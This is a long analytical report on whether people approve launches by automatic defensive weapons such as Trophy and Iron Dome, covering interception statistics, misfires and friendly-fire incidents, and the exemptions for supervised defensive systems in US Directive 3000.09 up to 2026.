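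Another version of Trophy appeared at the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris in June 2026. According to hirado.hu, EuroTrophy, the joint venture that sells the system in Europe, offered a new radar, StormGuard, designed to track many slow aerial targets at once. The Leopard 2 demonstration tank also carried eight small interceptor drones in two launchers at the back of the turret. These would engage drones, while the usual launchers would still engage missiles and grenades. Trophy could also pass target data to a remote-controlled gun on the tank.

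These additions weaken the case for automatic fire, because a slow drone detected far away can leave the crew time to approve an interceptor. The crew also has reason to check the target first, since friendly drones may be in the air. The report from Eurosatory does not specify whether the crew has to approve the launch.

Slow targets are also harder to classify. A system whose radar detects only fast objects can ignore birds and most drones, but one that must stop small attack drones has to distinguish them from birds and friendly drones flying at similar speeds. Speed and trajectory may not be enough to tell them apart.

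Machine learning, in which software learns to recognise targets from examples, might help. In 2017, SIPRI found that it was still used only experimentally in automatic target recognition, partly because developers could not be sure how such software would react to data unlike its training examples. Rafael may have moved beyond this since, but it has refused to describe the 2024 upgrade, so it is unclear what part, if any, artificial intelligence now plays in Trophy's classification. The American tests do not resolve this, because the last published round took place two years before Rafael announced the upgrade.

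## Iron Dome: who approves the launch, 2011 to 2026

Iron Dome protects towns rather than vehicles, so its operators usually have several seconds to decide whether to intercept a rocket, while a tank crew has a fraction of a second. Israel began developing it in 2007, the year after Hezbollah fired almost 4,000 rockets from Lebanon. It first shot down a rocket on 7 April 2011. Officers who have commanded its crews say a person approves each launch. One of its developers says it can also work automatically, but no public account establishes whether crews ever use it that way.

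### From radar to interceptor

An Iron Dome battery has a radar, a control centre and three or four launchers, each holding up to 20 interceptors. According to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a reference page from the American policy institute CSIS, a battery can engage rockets up to 70 kilometres away and defend up to 150 square kilometres. The interceptor, called Tamir, is 3 metres long and weighs 90 kilograms. It steers using radio updates from the ground and its own small radar, and its warhead explodes close to the rocket and throws fragments at it.

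Iron Dome leaves more incoming fire alone than the weapons described so far. Once a rocket's motor burns out, the control software, written by the Israeli company mPrest, predicts its impact point much as C-RAM does for a mortar bomb. If that point is in open country or the sea, the battery normally lets the rocket fall. If it is in a protected area, the software calculates more than 800 possible interceptions and picks the best, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*. It must respect no-fire zones and avoid friendly aircraft. Natan Barak, mPrest's chief executive, said in Globes' *Iron Dome developer* that the software favours interceptions at high altitude and over open ground, where debris should do less harm.

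The prediction has to be good, and small errors grow with distance. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket's range is

range = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is its speed when the motor stops, θ is its angle of climb at that moment and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the speed is squared, an error of 1% in measuring it moves the predicted impact point by about 2% of the range. That is 200 metres for a rocket flying 10 kilometres and 800 metres for one flying 40. The radar can reduce the error by tracking the rocket for longer, but this uses up time in which the interceptor could already be flying. Planners therefore need a margin around each protected area, and some interceptors will go to rockets that would have landed just outside it.

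### The map drawn in advance

CSIS reports that Palestinian groups fired about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells in the 2014 Gaza war, and that Israel identified about 800 of them as threats to population centres. An operator could affect the outcome only for those 800. The other 82% were never candidates for interception because, given the attackers' poor aim, they were not headed for areas mapped as protected.

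People draw that map of protected areas. An area is protected if decision makers have given it high priority because many people live there or because it has strategic importance, according to Mitchell's *Iron Dome*, an article based on interviews with the developers. The number of batteries limits what the map can include. Senior officers make some of the choices between places and the government makes others, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel is only a decade or two from impenetrable air defenses* (2020).

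These choices were contentious before the first battery was in service. Zion Shai, a retired air defence colonel, wrote in the Israeli military's journal *Maarachot* that a commander often has to ask what *not* to defend. He cited a lecture by Gadi Eizenkot, then the general in charge of northern Israel, who said that Iron Dome's main purpose was to protect military bases and headquarters rather than civilians. Israel has instead used it mostly to defend towns. But Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, then commander of Israel's air defences, warned in 2017 that in another war with Hezbollah his forces would give priority to dense cities and important assets over thinly populated areas.

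Commanders also set how readily the system reacts. Haimovich said in 2018 that in quiet periods he would intercept threats that he would let through in an emergency, and might fire two interceptors at one target. The system could therefore fire two interceptors at a rocket in a quiet period and none at a rocket on the same path in an emergency, even if operators judged both rockets the same way.

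### Who presses the button

Ynetnews' *Trigger fingers*, published in April 2017, gives the most detailed account by an operator. It includes interviews with three officers who had each ordered an interception with a different system. One of them, Lieutenant Dima Kisilov, was commanding an Iron Dome shift near Eilat, in Israel's far south, in February 2017 when four rockets appeared on the screen. He had to work out whether they threatened the city or were part of the fighting inside Egypt's Sinai peninsula. He asked the technician, who had slightly different data, what he saw, and then decided to intercept, all in 14 seconds.

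When the interviewer asked whether the system did this work for him, Kisilov answered "Not really" and said there was "no such thing as auto-pilot". He said that the radar also picks up birds and clouds, and that the crew has to interpret the data. Crews learn from the start that they will have nobody to consult, he said.

An officer responsible for the Haifa area gave a similar description seven years later in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*. He decides for his group and approves firing at the target, sometimes with only three to five seconds to do so. When the target was a slow reconnaissance drone, he had enough time to ask a superior for permission.

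The developers' accounts mostly agree. Defense Update reports that the system suggests a solution and "requests the operator's permission", and that the operator can choose another plan or a particular launcher. The head of the Iron Dome project at Rafael, identified only as Uzi, told Mitchell that the operator presses "confirm" and the system then decides exactly when to launch. This is management by consent, though the operator does not control the exact launch time. An operator quoted in Israel Today's *Everything You Wanted Know About Israel's Iron Dome* also says that soldiers always make the final decision. That article is a weaker source because it calls the Tamir heat-seeking.

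Other writers describe Iron Dome as automatic. NDTV's *How Hamas Outfoxed Israel's Iron Dome, A Nearly Impenetrable Air Defence* says the launcher fires automatically at rockets heading for populated areas. Tal Mimran, an international lawyer quoted in AFCEA's *Iron Dome and the Next Anti-Missile Weapon*, calls it "the closest system you have to real automation", although the article also says the system "recommends" a course to its operators. Block's *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System* (2017) uses "human-in-the-loop" in its abstract but later classifies Iron Dome as a human-supervised weapon that selects and engages targets itself. As with C-RAM, the sources disagree partly because some describe the equipment and leave out the person who approves the shot.

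The soldiers' accounts deserve more weight on this point than second-hand descriptions. The soldiers' accounts aren't neutral, since the army had a reason to present its young officers as decision makers. But Uzi described the same button, and he worked for the manufacturer, which had good reason to advertise automation.

### Is there an automatic mode?

Iron Dome probably has an automatic mode. Barak told Mitchell that the system "can function automatically" but lets operators intervene in several ways. Block refers to an "automated setting" and links it to the number of rockets that may arrive without warning. Neither explains when a crew would select it.

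Barak also said that at short range the battery has less than a second to launch once its computer has calculated that a rocket will hit a protected area. Nobody can read a track and approve a shot that quickly, so short-range interceptions would have to be automatic if he meant the whole process, including the decision. He may have meant only the computer's processing time. In a talk reported by Hayadan, an Israeli science website, he again gave a reaction time of under a second from detection, without mentioning the operator. A false alarm in March 2018 supports the view that he meant only the computer's time, because Haimovich said that the crew had five seconds to decide about what looked like a rocket fired from only five kilometres away.

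An automatic mode would be most useful during large salvos, when approvals could form a queue like the one calculated earlier. The best account comes from an officer identified as N, who took command of a battery near Gaza on the morning of 7 October 2023, during the heaviest attack Iron Dome had faced. She told The Jerusalem Post that "it is all automatic in your head". She was describing her own trained reactions, not a console setting, and it is unclear from the article whether she approved interceptions one by one.

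The public evidence shows that operators normally approve launches and that the system can probably fire without their approval. It does not show that crews switched to automatic fire in 2014, 2021 or 2023. Israel has not disclosed whether an operator can approve launches against several rockets with one button press. Block, citing the Israeli analyst Yiftah Shapir, says the number of rockets needed to overwhelm the system is secret.

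### What the interception rate measures

Israel's official rates cover only rockets that the system selected for interception. The first three rows of the table use CSIS's figures. The last comes from All Israel News, which reported on a single round of fire from Gaza.

| Fighting | Fired | Judged threatening | Intercepted | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | not given | 400 | not given | 85% |
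| Summer 2014 | 4,500 | about 800 | 735 | 90% |
| May 2021 | over 4,000 | about 1,500 | 1,428 | 90% or 95% |
| One round of fire | 104 | not given | 24 | 90.5% |

It is reasonable to leave harmless rockets out of the interception rate, because a rate based on every rocket fired would count the ones the system correctly ignored as failures. In 2012, according to *The Almost Impenetrable Dome* on Michael Oren's website, Iron Dome stopped about a quarter of all the rockets fired at Israel but close to 80% of those heading for populated areas.

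The rate also depends on the computer's prediction of where each rocket would have landed, which nobody can check once an interceptor destroys the rocket. If the software wrongly predicted that some rockets would hit a town, shooting them down would raise the number of successes without protecting anyone.

The rate also does not measure how often an interceptor works. Hayadan's *So far, considerable success rates have been recorded in intercepting the rockets* (2012) quotes Israel's defence minister as saying that batteries had launched over 500 interceptors, sometimes two at one rocket, and stopped about 400 rockets, which is at most 0.8 rockets per interceptor. His figure for rockets stopped conflicts with CSIS, which gives 400 as the number of threatening rockets, not the number stopped.

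The figures may also leave out equipment failures. In the round of fire in the last row, Iron Dome stopped only six of the first ten rockets heading for populated areas because of a technical problem. With those four misses counted, 24 interceptions would give a rate of at most 86%, but the published rate was 90.5%. Perhaps the military left out rockets that the faulty battery never engaged. The figures may also be wrong, since the article's breakdown of where the 104 rockets went adds up to 144.

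The highest figure, 96%, comes from Daniel Gold, the general who started the programme. He claimed this recent success rate in The Week's *'Iron Dome had 96 pc success'* (2023), an interview from about three months before the October attack, but did not say how many rockets it covered.

### Postol's challenge

Theodore Postol, the physicist who analysed Patriot's ghost tracks, argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2014 that the true rate was far lower, perhaps 5% or less. He counted an interception as successful only if it destroyed the rocket's warhead. He argued that a Tamir must meet the rocket almost head-on to do this, because otherwise its fragments hit the tail or miss, and the warhead still falls and explodes. In the videos of smoke trails he studied, many interceptors seemed to approach from the side or from behind. He credited Israel's low casualties to its sirens and shelters.

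Israeli experts rejected Postol's conclusion and objected to his use of amateur video. The clips are poor evidence because an interceptor stops leaving a trail when its motor burns out, so its last turn may be invisible. The incoming rocket is usually invisible too. But Postol's distinction between hitting a rocket and destroying its warhead is fair, and Israel has not published data showing how often its interceptors do each.

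Deaths per rocket give a rough check on the share of dangerous rockets Iron Dome stopped. Ynetnews gives one death for every 110 rockets in the Gaza fighting that began in 2008, before Iron Dome existed, one for every 250 in 2012 and one for every 750 in 2014. If nothing else had changed, these figures would mean that Iron Dome stopped about 56% of dangerous rockets in 2012 and about 85% in 2014. Stopping 5% would have raised the 2008 figure only from 110 rockets per death to about 116. Israel had two batteries in April 2011 and nine in 2014, so wider coverage may explain some of the increase from 56% to 85%.

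Warnings and shelters may also have improved, and the attackers' rockets and targets changed. The number of deaths in 2014 works out at about six, so one rocket landing in a crowd would have changed the ratio a great deal. The comparison makes Postol's 5% hard to believe, because sirens and shelters would have had to become more than six times as effective in about six years, but it cannot distinguish an interception rate of 90% from one of 75%.

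### 7 October 2023 and the wars since

On 7 October 2023, Hamas fired 1,400 rockets in the first 20 minutes of its attack on southern Israel. JNS's *IDF report highlights failure of air defense system on Oct 7* describes the Israeli military's inquiry, which found that some batteries near Gaza malfunctioned at the start and intercepted nothing. Many others ran out of interceptors, and the invasion cut some of their supply routes. Rockets killed 14 people, a fairly low number that the inquiry attributed to sirens sounding in time.

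Seven of the dead were in Bedouin communities that JNS calls "unprotected". The word could mean that the communities had no shelters, lay outside the areas Iron Dome defended, or both.

The inquiry is more convincing than the official praise. Moshe Patel, the head of Israel's missile defence organisation, said in CSIS's *Israel's Missile Defense Engagements Since October 7th* that the whole architecture worked very well that day. N also said that her unit did not run out of interceptors, because a separate team kept bringing more. That may be true of her battery, but three soldiers from her battalion died on their way to collect more. Reuters' *Israel's Iron Dome* mentions a reported interception rate of about 90% for the attack. Launchers could still have been empty at that rate if it leaves out rockets that nobody tried to intercept.

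Slow approval was probably less of a problem than the number of interceptors ready to fire. If the same share of rockets threatened populated areas as in 2014, some 250 of the 1,400 needed a decision, or about one every five seconds across all the batteries. The rate must have been much higher at times. But a battery with three or four full launchers has only 60 to 80 interceptors ready, and one operator who took three seconds over each launch would use them all in three or four minutes, leaving none for an automatic mode to fire.

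Iron Dome's record since then is harder to establish. Officers told The Jerusalem Post in early 2024 that its interception rate was still about 90%, while Lawfare's *Missile Defense in the Israel-Hamas War* noted that the military had not yet published a rate for the war. Hezbollah sometimes got past the defences with anti-tank missiles, which fly lower than rockets and on different paths. For the 2025 war with Iran, The Jerusalem Post reported that Israeli and American systems together stopped about 86% of ballistic missiles and 99% of drones. Other systems handle long-range ballistic missiles, so the 86% figure and the Iranian missile strikes on Dimona and Arad in March 2026 provide almost no evidence about Iron Dome's performance.

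### Firing at machine-gun bullets, March 2018

Late on 25 March 2018, sirens sounded across southern Israel and Iron Dome fired a salvo of interceptors. The system had misidentified machine-gun fire from a Hamas live-fire exercise in Gaza as rockets heading towards the Israeli community of Zikim. Reports of the number of interceptors range from 10 (Ahronheim, *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, 2018) to about 20 (Gross, *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*). The interceptors self-destructed when they found no target, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say* (2018).

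Haimovich denied any human or technical error. He blamed "oversensitivity", as the air force had made the system more sensitive because of unrest along the border. Soon after the event, defence sources had told The Jewish Chronicle that another sensor had probably malfunctioned. Haimovich gave his explanation later, after an inquiry, but he was defending his own command.

People did approve this launch. *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* (Zitun) quotes Haimovich as saying "we had five seconds to decide", and The Jewish Press reports that he praised the operators' decision as brave and professional. The operators did not stop the error because their screens showed what looked like a ballistic launch and their instructions were to take no chances with civilians. Someone with more time could have considered that Hamas was holding an exercise and, according to Israeli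 intelligence, did not want a major escalation. With five seconds and those instructions, the operators were unlikely to refuse.

Those orders made sense if the only cost was the interceptors, at about $50,000 each, but Israeli tanks also shelled Hamas positions that night. Gross suggests that the army may have believed the gunfire was aimed at Israel. The military took 40 minutes to acknowledge that there had been no rockets. Shelling in response to an attack that never happened is more likely to kill people than a needless interception, and the army did not have to decide on it in five seconds.

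### Friendly aircraft, from May 2021

During fighting in May 2021, an Iron Dome battery shot down an Israeli Skylark, a small reconnaissance drone. The Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome shot down IDF drone during recent operation* reports that the military confirmed this but gave no cause. Defense Mirror's *Israel's Iron Dome Shoots Own Drone*, citing the newspaper Haaretz, says the crew mistook the drone for a hostile aircraft. If so, the operators approved the shot, or at least misidentified the drone as the computer had.

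Approval had a better chance of preventing this error than the one in 2018, because a Skylark is slow and the crew may well have had time to ask whether Israeli drones were flying nearby. Getting a correct answer is harder. Artillery Corps teams launch Skylarks by hand to support troops on the ground, and drones of this size are very unlikely to carry identification equipment, according to The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones*. Unless the team had reported its flight to the air defence network, the operator would have seen only a small, slow object on a screen.

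The same month, an Iron Dome interceptor nearly destroyed an Israeli F-15 fighter. According to Israel National News, the operators launched at a rocket, but the interceptor changed direction and locked on to the jet. Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021) says instead that the missile was fired after the jet was mistaken for a target. Both report that the operators noticed and made the interceptor self-destruct, which Israel Hayom says happened seconds before it would have hit. Fragments damaged the jet, whose crew learned what had happened only after landing.

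If the first account is right, requiring approval could not have prevented the incident, because the operator had approved a launch against a real rocket. The F-15 survived because someone kept watching after the launch and could still abort. In the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18, the crew could also have aborted after launch but did not.

An Iron Dome interceptor destroyed another misidentified Skylark near the Lebanese border during the later fighting with Hezbollah, according to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iron Dome's new nemesis*. Senior officers said such mistakes had brought down several of the unit's drones, but the military has not released a full count.

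## How US policy exempts supervised defensive systems, 2012 to 2026

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012, covers American weapons that can fire without an operator's approval. Senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before troops use them. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles from incoming fire have been exempt from this requirement since 2012. In January 2023 the department issued a new version of the directive, which extends the exemption to weapons that defend drones. President Trump ordered another update in June 2026.

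### The two texts side by side

The 2012 exemption allowed supervised weapons to select targets, other than humans, for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The 2023 version keeps that phrase but changes what the weapon may fire at, where it may be placed and what it may protect.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
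| Permitted targets | Any except humans | "Materiel targets" |
| Bases | Static defence of manned installations | Static defence of installations with personnel, including by weapons based elsewhere on a network |
| Crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft | Onboard defence | Onboard or networked defence |
| Drones and robot vehicles | No exemption | Exempt when "operationally deployed" |
| Written finding that the exemption applies | No requirement | Before development and again before fielding |

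Dropping the word "human" changes nothing, because both glossaries define an operator as a person. Both versions also exempt semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

The 2012 policy required designers of semi-autonomous weapons mounted on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that the weapons would not start choosing their own targets if communications failed. The 2023 policy omits this requirement. The omission may matter less than it seems to, because a weapon built to choose its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and would therefore need a senior review unless an exemption covered it. However, the 2023 policy added an exemption that might cover such a weapon if it is defending the vehicle that carries it.

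### What each condition requires

The attack must be "time-critical" or a "saturation" attack, but neither version defines those terms. A grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres is time-critical by any definition. A single slow drone that gives the operator more than a minute probably is not, though a swarm of them could count as a saturation attack. Mortar bombs fall between the grenade and the single drone, and officials have no numerical threshold for deciding whether a counter-mortar gun is exempt.

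The weapon must also be intercepting an attempted attack. The exemption covers destroying a rocket in flight, but not searching for its launcher. People must be at the base or on board the vehicle, so an automatic gun guarding an unstaffed depot would not qualify. The exemption for bases is not limited to war zones, so a gun guarding a barracks in Texas would qualify.

The exemption also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. The same gun can be exempt when it defends a base against rockets but need a senior review for another use. Combatant commanders, who run American military operations around the world, must make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. This rule matters in practice because changing a weapon's mode or target list is much easier than building a new gun.

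### What the exemption waives, and what remains

The exemption waives only the senior review. Three officials must approve a weapon that needs this review, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US military, take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

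Neither approval comes at the beginning. For smaller programmes, formal development starts only after a review of the preliminary design, and fielding means operational use, not trials or exercises. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, also pointed out that the directive does not cover science and technology research.

At each stage the officials must verify seven points, most of which repeat duties that also apply to exempt weapons. An exception is the requirement to check, before development, that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". The 2012 review had no such item, and the 2023 text does not spell out this requirement for exempt weapons. Yet the main danger of counter-rocket, counter-mortar and active protection systems is harm to non-targets, such as an infantryman beside a tank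 or the crew of a friendly jet.

Exempt weapons are still subject to many rules. Paragraph 1.2.a requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. It also requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under paragraph 1.2.b, anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement. In the department's news report *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) stressed that this duty had not changed. The services must also obtain a legal review and certify that operators are properly trained.

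So an exempt weapon has to meet nearly the same standard as any other, but three senior officials do not have to confirm that it does. That could matter when testing is lenient, as the Army's tests of Trophy were in 2017. The Pentagon's testing office publicly criticised those tests, so there was oversight without a senior review, but the three officials could have stopped the Army from fielding the system.

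Paragraph 2.2.b of the 2023 text added a requirement for a written finding to support any exemption. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the Pentagon's purchasing rules require this finding before development and again before fielding. A programme therefore cannot skip the review unless someone has decided that the weapon is exempt. The directive does not require anyone to publish the finding. A working group of officials from across the department can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only if the service or agency asks.

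US policy accepts some risk of error. The 2023 glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets". The Air Force's restriction on Patriot in April 2003 came close to a policy of never engaging.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials involved in the senior review may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it temporarily for a weapon outside the exemptions. The 2012 text did not allow the waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 text drops that exception from the waiver paragraph, but another part of it still requires legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

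### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate". The phrase "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each shot, appears in neither version, although many people believe that American policy requires it.

Under the 2023 text, officials conducting a senior review check that the design allows for that judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes" for the weapon, which suggests that people may exercise it at those stages. A captain who sets Phalanx to automatic because missiles are in the air exercises judgement in planning and employment, even though nobody selects the individual target. If the directive required approval of every shot, it would prohibit the operator-supervised autonomous weapons it defines.

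The directive also does not ban weapons that fall outside the exemption, which senior officials can review and approve. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Horowitz told reporters in 2023.

Pentagon statements have helped to prolong the misunderstanding. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an official told Bloomberg in 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Trophy, which is mounted on American tanks, selects and strikes targets without the crew's approval. The official's statement can be accurate only if Trophy's software does not count as AI, or if intercepting a missile does not count as striking a target. Either reading may be defensible, but members of the public are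 unlikely to realize that the statement depends on one.

### Four weapons and the flow chart

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs a senior review. It comes down to four questions, and a "yes" to any of them sends the weapon through the ordinary purchasing process:

1. Is the weapon meant only for semi-autonomous use, or has a senior review already approved something not substantially different?
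2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon against materiel that defends crewed vehicles or staffed bases from time-critical or saturation attacks?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon against materiel that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel?

**Trophy on an Abrams tank.** Nobody selects the target, so Trophy is not semi-autonomous. It passes the second question because it protects a crewed tank, fires at missiles and grenades, and faces attacks that last a second or two. The only doubt is whether a crew that cannot stop the first interceptor counts as supervising the system. The Army chose Trophy while the 2012 text was in force, and that version's phrase "onboard defense of manned platforms" also describes Trophy well.

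New functions could change whether Trophy is exempt from senior review. If a future Trophy fired automatically at single, slow drones, someone would have to justify treating those attacks as time-critical. If it passed a grenadier's position to a gun that then fired on its own, the gun would need senior review under either version of the directive, even if its purpose was defensive, because its target would be a person.

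In the Army's accounts of C-RAM in Iraq, a battle captain approves the shot. A gun that could fire only with this approval would qualify for the written exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. However, the C-RAM gun also has an automatic mode, and the exemption excludes any weapon with a mode in which the military intends it to work autonomously. The crew's habit of approving shots may therefore not be enough to exempt the gun.

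A gun with both modes counts as autonomous, so the second question applies to it. It is exempt if its purpose is to stop rockets and mortar bombs aimed at a staffed base and an operator can halt it. The automatic mode does not by itself trigger a senior review, but the exemption now depends on the gun's purpose, so a commander who put the gun on automatic to stop vehicles at the gate would need specific approval.

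The Army sent C-RAM guns to Iraq seven years before the directive existed, so whether they need review matters mainly when somebody modifies them. A modified weapon that has never been reviewed needs a review unless its intended use falls within an exemption.

Under the 2012 text, a driverless vehicle with an automatic defence would have needed a senior review because it is not a manned platform. Since 2023 it has passed the third question, as long as it is on operations and an operator can intervene. The version of Trophy that appears to shut down when an uncrewed vehicle loses contact with its operator would easily meet those conditions. A version that kept firing would be harder to call supervised, because the operator could not stop it.

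The directive does not require the department to publish its findings, so outsiders have to work out these answers themselves, and Pentagon lawyers may have reached different ones.

### "Local", "supervised" and "materiel"

Neither version defines "local", and networked defence makes the word harder to apply. In 2012 it seemed natural to assume that the weapon stood at the base or on the vehicle it protected. Now the weapon can be somewhere else, so "local" must describe the protected area, which could be a few hundred metres across, as with a C-RAM gun, or large enough to hold a city.

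Patriot is the most important test case. Suppose the Army wanted to develop a new version and use its automatic mode to protect an airbase from ballistic missiles. An operator would supervise the weapon, the targets would be missiles, people would live on the base, and the attacks would be time-critical. Only the word "local" could exclude such a weapon from the exemption, and the directive does not make clear whether it does. The flow chart omits the word. This ambiguity is serious because wide-area systems operate among far more friendly aircraft than close-in guns do, as the shootdowns of 2003 showed.

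The 2023 text provides some protection elsewhere by requiring all autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. The 2012 version mentioned only the timeframe.

A system counts as supervised only if its operator can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If that means the operator must have a chance to veto each shot, Trophy does not qualify for the exemption, because a tank crew has too little time to intervene.

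The wording supports a looser reading, because it refers to "engagements" in the plural and allows some damage before the operator steps in. On this reading, Trophy is supervised if the crew can switch it off after one mistaken launch and before the next. The exemption's purpose also supports this reading, since it exists for attacks that may be too fast for a person to handle. Requiring time to veto a launch would exclude vehicle defences, which are among the clearest examples of the systems the exemption was meant to cover.

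But the looser reading works only if the damage from a single mistake is acceptable. When the USS *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired at chaff and hit the *Missouri*, nobody was hurt. An interceptor launched beside a squad of infantry could kill several people before the crew understood what had happened. Switching the system off afterwards can prevent further accidents but not the first. For fast weapons, protection therefore has to come from testing and from the decision to switch the system on, since supervision adds little.

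The directive refers readers to the military's dictionary for a definition of "materiel". The word plainly covers rockets, shells and drones and excludes a soldier on foot. It is less clear whether it covers a crewed aircraft, which is an object with people inside.

The 2012 text forbade "selecting humans as targets". One could argue that a weapon that picks out a bomber has selected the aircraft and not its crew, or that this distinction doesn't matter because the crew is attacked either way. The word "materiel" in the 2023 text makes the first argument easier, as does the glossary, which lists a flight of enemy aircraft and a formation of enemy tanks as examples of target groups. The 2023 wording looks narrower than the old one but may leave more room for automatic fire at crewed machines. This matters in practice because Phalanx can engage helicopters and small boats.

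If a gun meant to intercept missiles shoots down a friendly jet, the directive treats this as an unintended engagement. The gun keeps its exemption, because the exemption depends on intended use. The computer's tests also do not have to ensure that the target is a missile.

### The argument over the 2023 additions

Horowitz called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said that bureaucratic deadlines had driven the new version. The deadline explanation is plausible, since the original text set an expiry date of November 2022. Whether the changes were minor depends on the addition.

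The newer wording on networked defence mostly brought the policy into line with how these weapons already worked, since C-RAM was a network from the start. A base needs defence just as much when the best position for the gun is outside its fence. The old wording also suited ships and tanks poorly, because "onboard defense" did not clearly allow one vehicle's launcher to protect a neighbouring vehicle.

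But a network can spread mistakes as well as warnings, as happened with the false missile reports before the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown. The exemption includes no extra condition to address this risk.

The clause on drones and robot vehicles is harder to call a refinement, but there is a reasonable case for the clause. The operator must still be able to intervene, and the targets must still be objects. An armed force that sends out many robot boats cannot easily put each new self-defence system through two rounds of senior approval. Crews would also have less reason to go into danger if the robots survived.

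The objection is that the clause lacks most of the limits that apply when there are people to protect. It omits the words "local", "intercept", "time-critical" and "saturation". This seems unlikely to be a drafting error, because the flow chart specifies the kind of attack in its question on crewed vehicles but not in its question on robots. Read literally, the clause could cover a robot ship that automatically fires on an approaching crewed patrol boat that has not attacked, if the boat counts as materiel. The rules of engagement and the law of war might well forbid the shot, but the ship's design would not have gone through senior review before it was built.

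The more natural reading of "defending" implies an attack that is under way or at least imminent. That reading is less convincing here because the same document carefully spells out the attack one clause earlier.

Outsiders have little evidence of how the policy works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Department of Defense was unwilling to discuss its senior reviews nine months after the update. Without knowing how many weapons have been reviewed and how many exempted, outsiders cannot tell whether the exemption covers a few guns or most of what the military builds.

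### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on artificial intelligence in national security. It gave the secretary of war, as the administration calls the secretary of defense, 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and required him to review the directive every year after that.

That deadline passed on 3 September, and by 4 December there was no public sign of a new version of the directive. In March, before the order, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the latest update. The presidential memorandum orders a change to the directive but does not make one, so the 2023 exemptions still apply unless the Pentagon has issued a replacement without announcing it.

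The memorandum does not mention the exemption, so it is hard to predict how the update will affect it. The instruction to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" could lead officials to exempt more weapons or to drop the senior review. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This resembles the existing idea of supervision, and it also leaves open whether an operator must be able to stop a shot or only switch the weapon off after it.

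CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes a wider change: treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. In networked defence, this would shift attention from the gun to the software that assigns it a target, and officials would have to decide whether an exemption for the gun also covered software that served other weapons. Tan also wants new definitions, but calls for an update rather than an overhaul.

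### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon did not announce the revision publicly, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's account in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

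The first of these ideas is old in defence against rockets and missiles, where Phalanx has initiated actions under human monitoring since 1980. The new suggestion is that the same arrangement could apply to targeting in general, where the target may be a building or a group of people and there may be hours to decide.

The doctrine does not change the directive's exemptions. Directive 3000.09 binds the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, so a doctrine chapter about what the force may one day need does not authorise anyone to field a weapon without a required review. According to Bloomberg, the doctrine recognises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A commander who wanted to use an automatic defensive gun against people would still need specific approval from the senior officials.

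### The counter-drone memo of September 2026

Drones over American bases are the more immediate pressure. In December 2025 the Department of War replaced about ten older memos with one policy that gave commanders more discretion to act against drones, according to its *Fact Sheet*. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a further memo to speed up the purchase and fielding of counter-drone equipment (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

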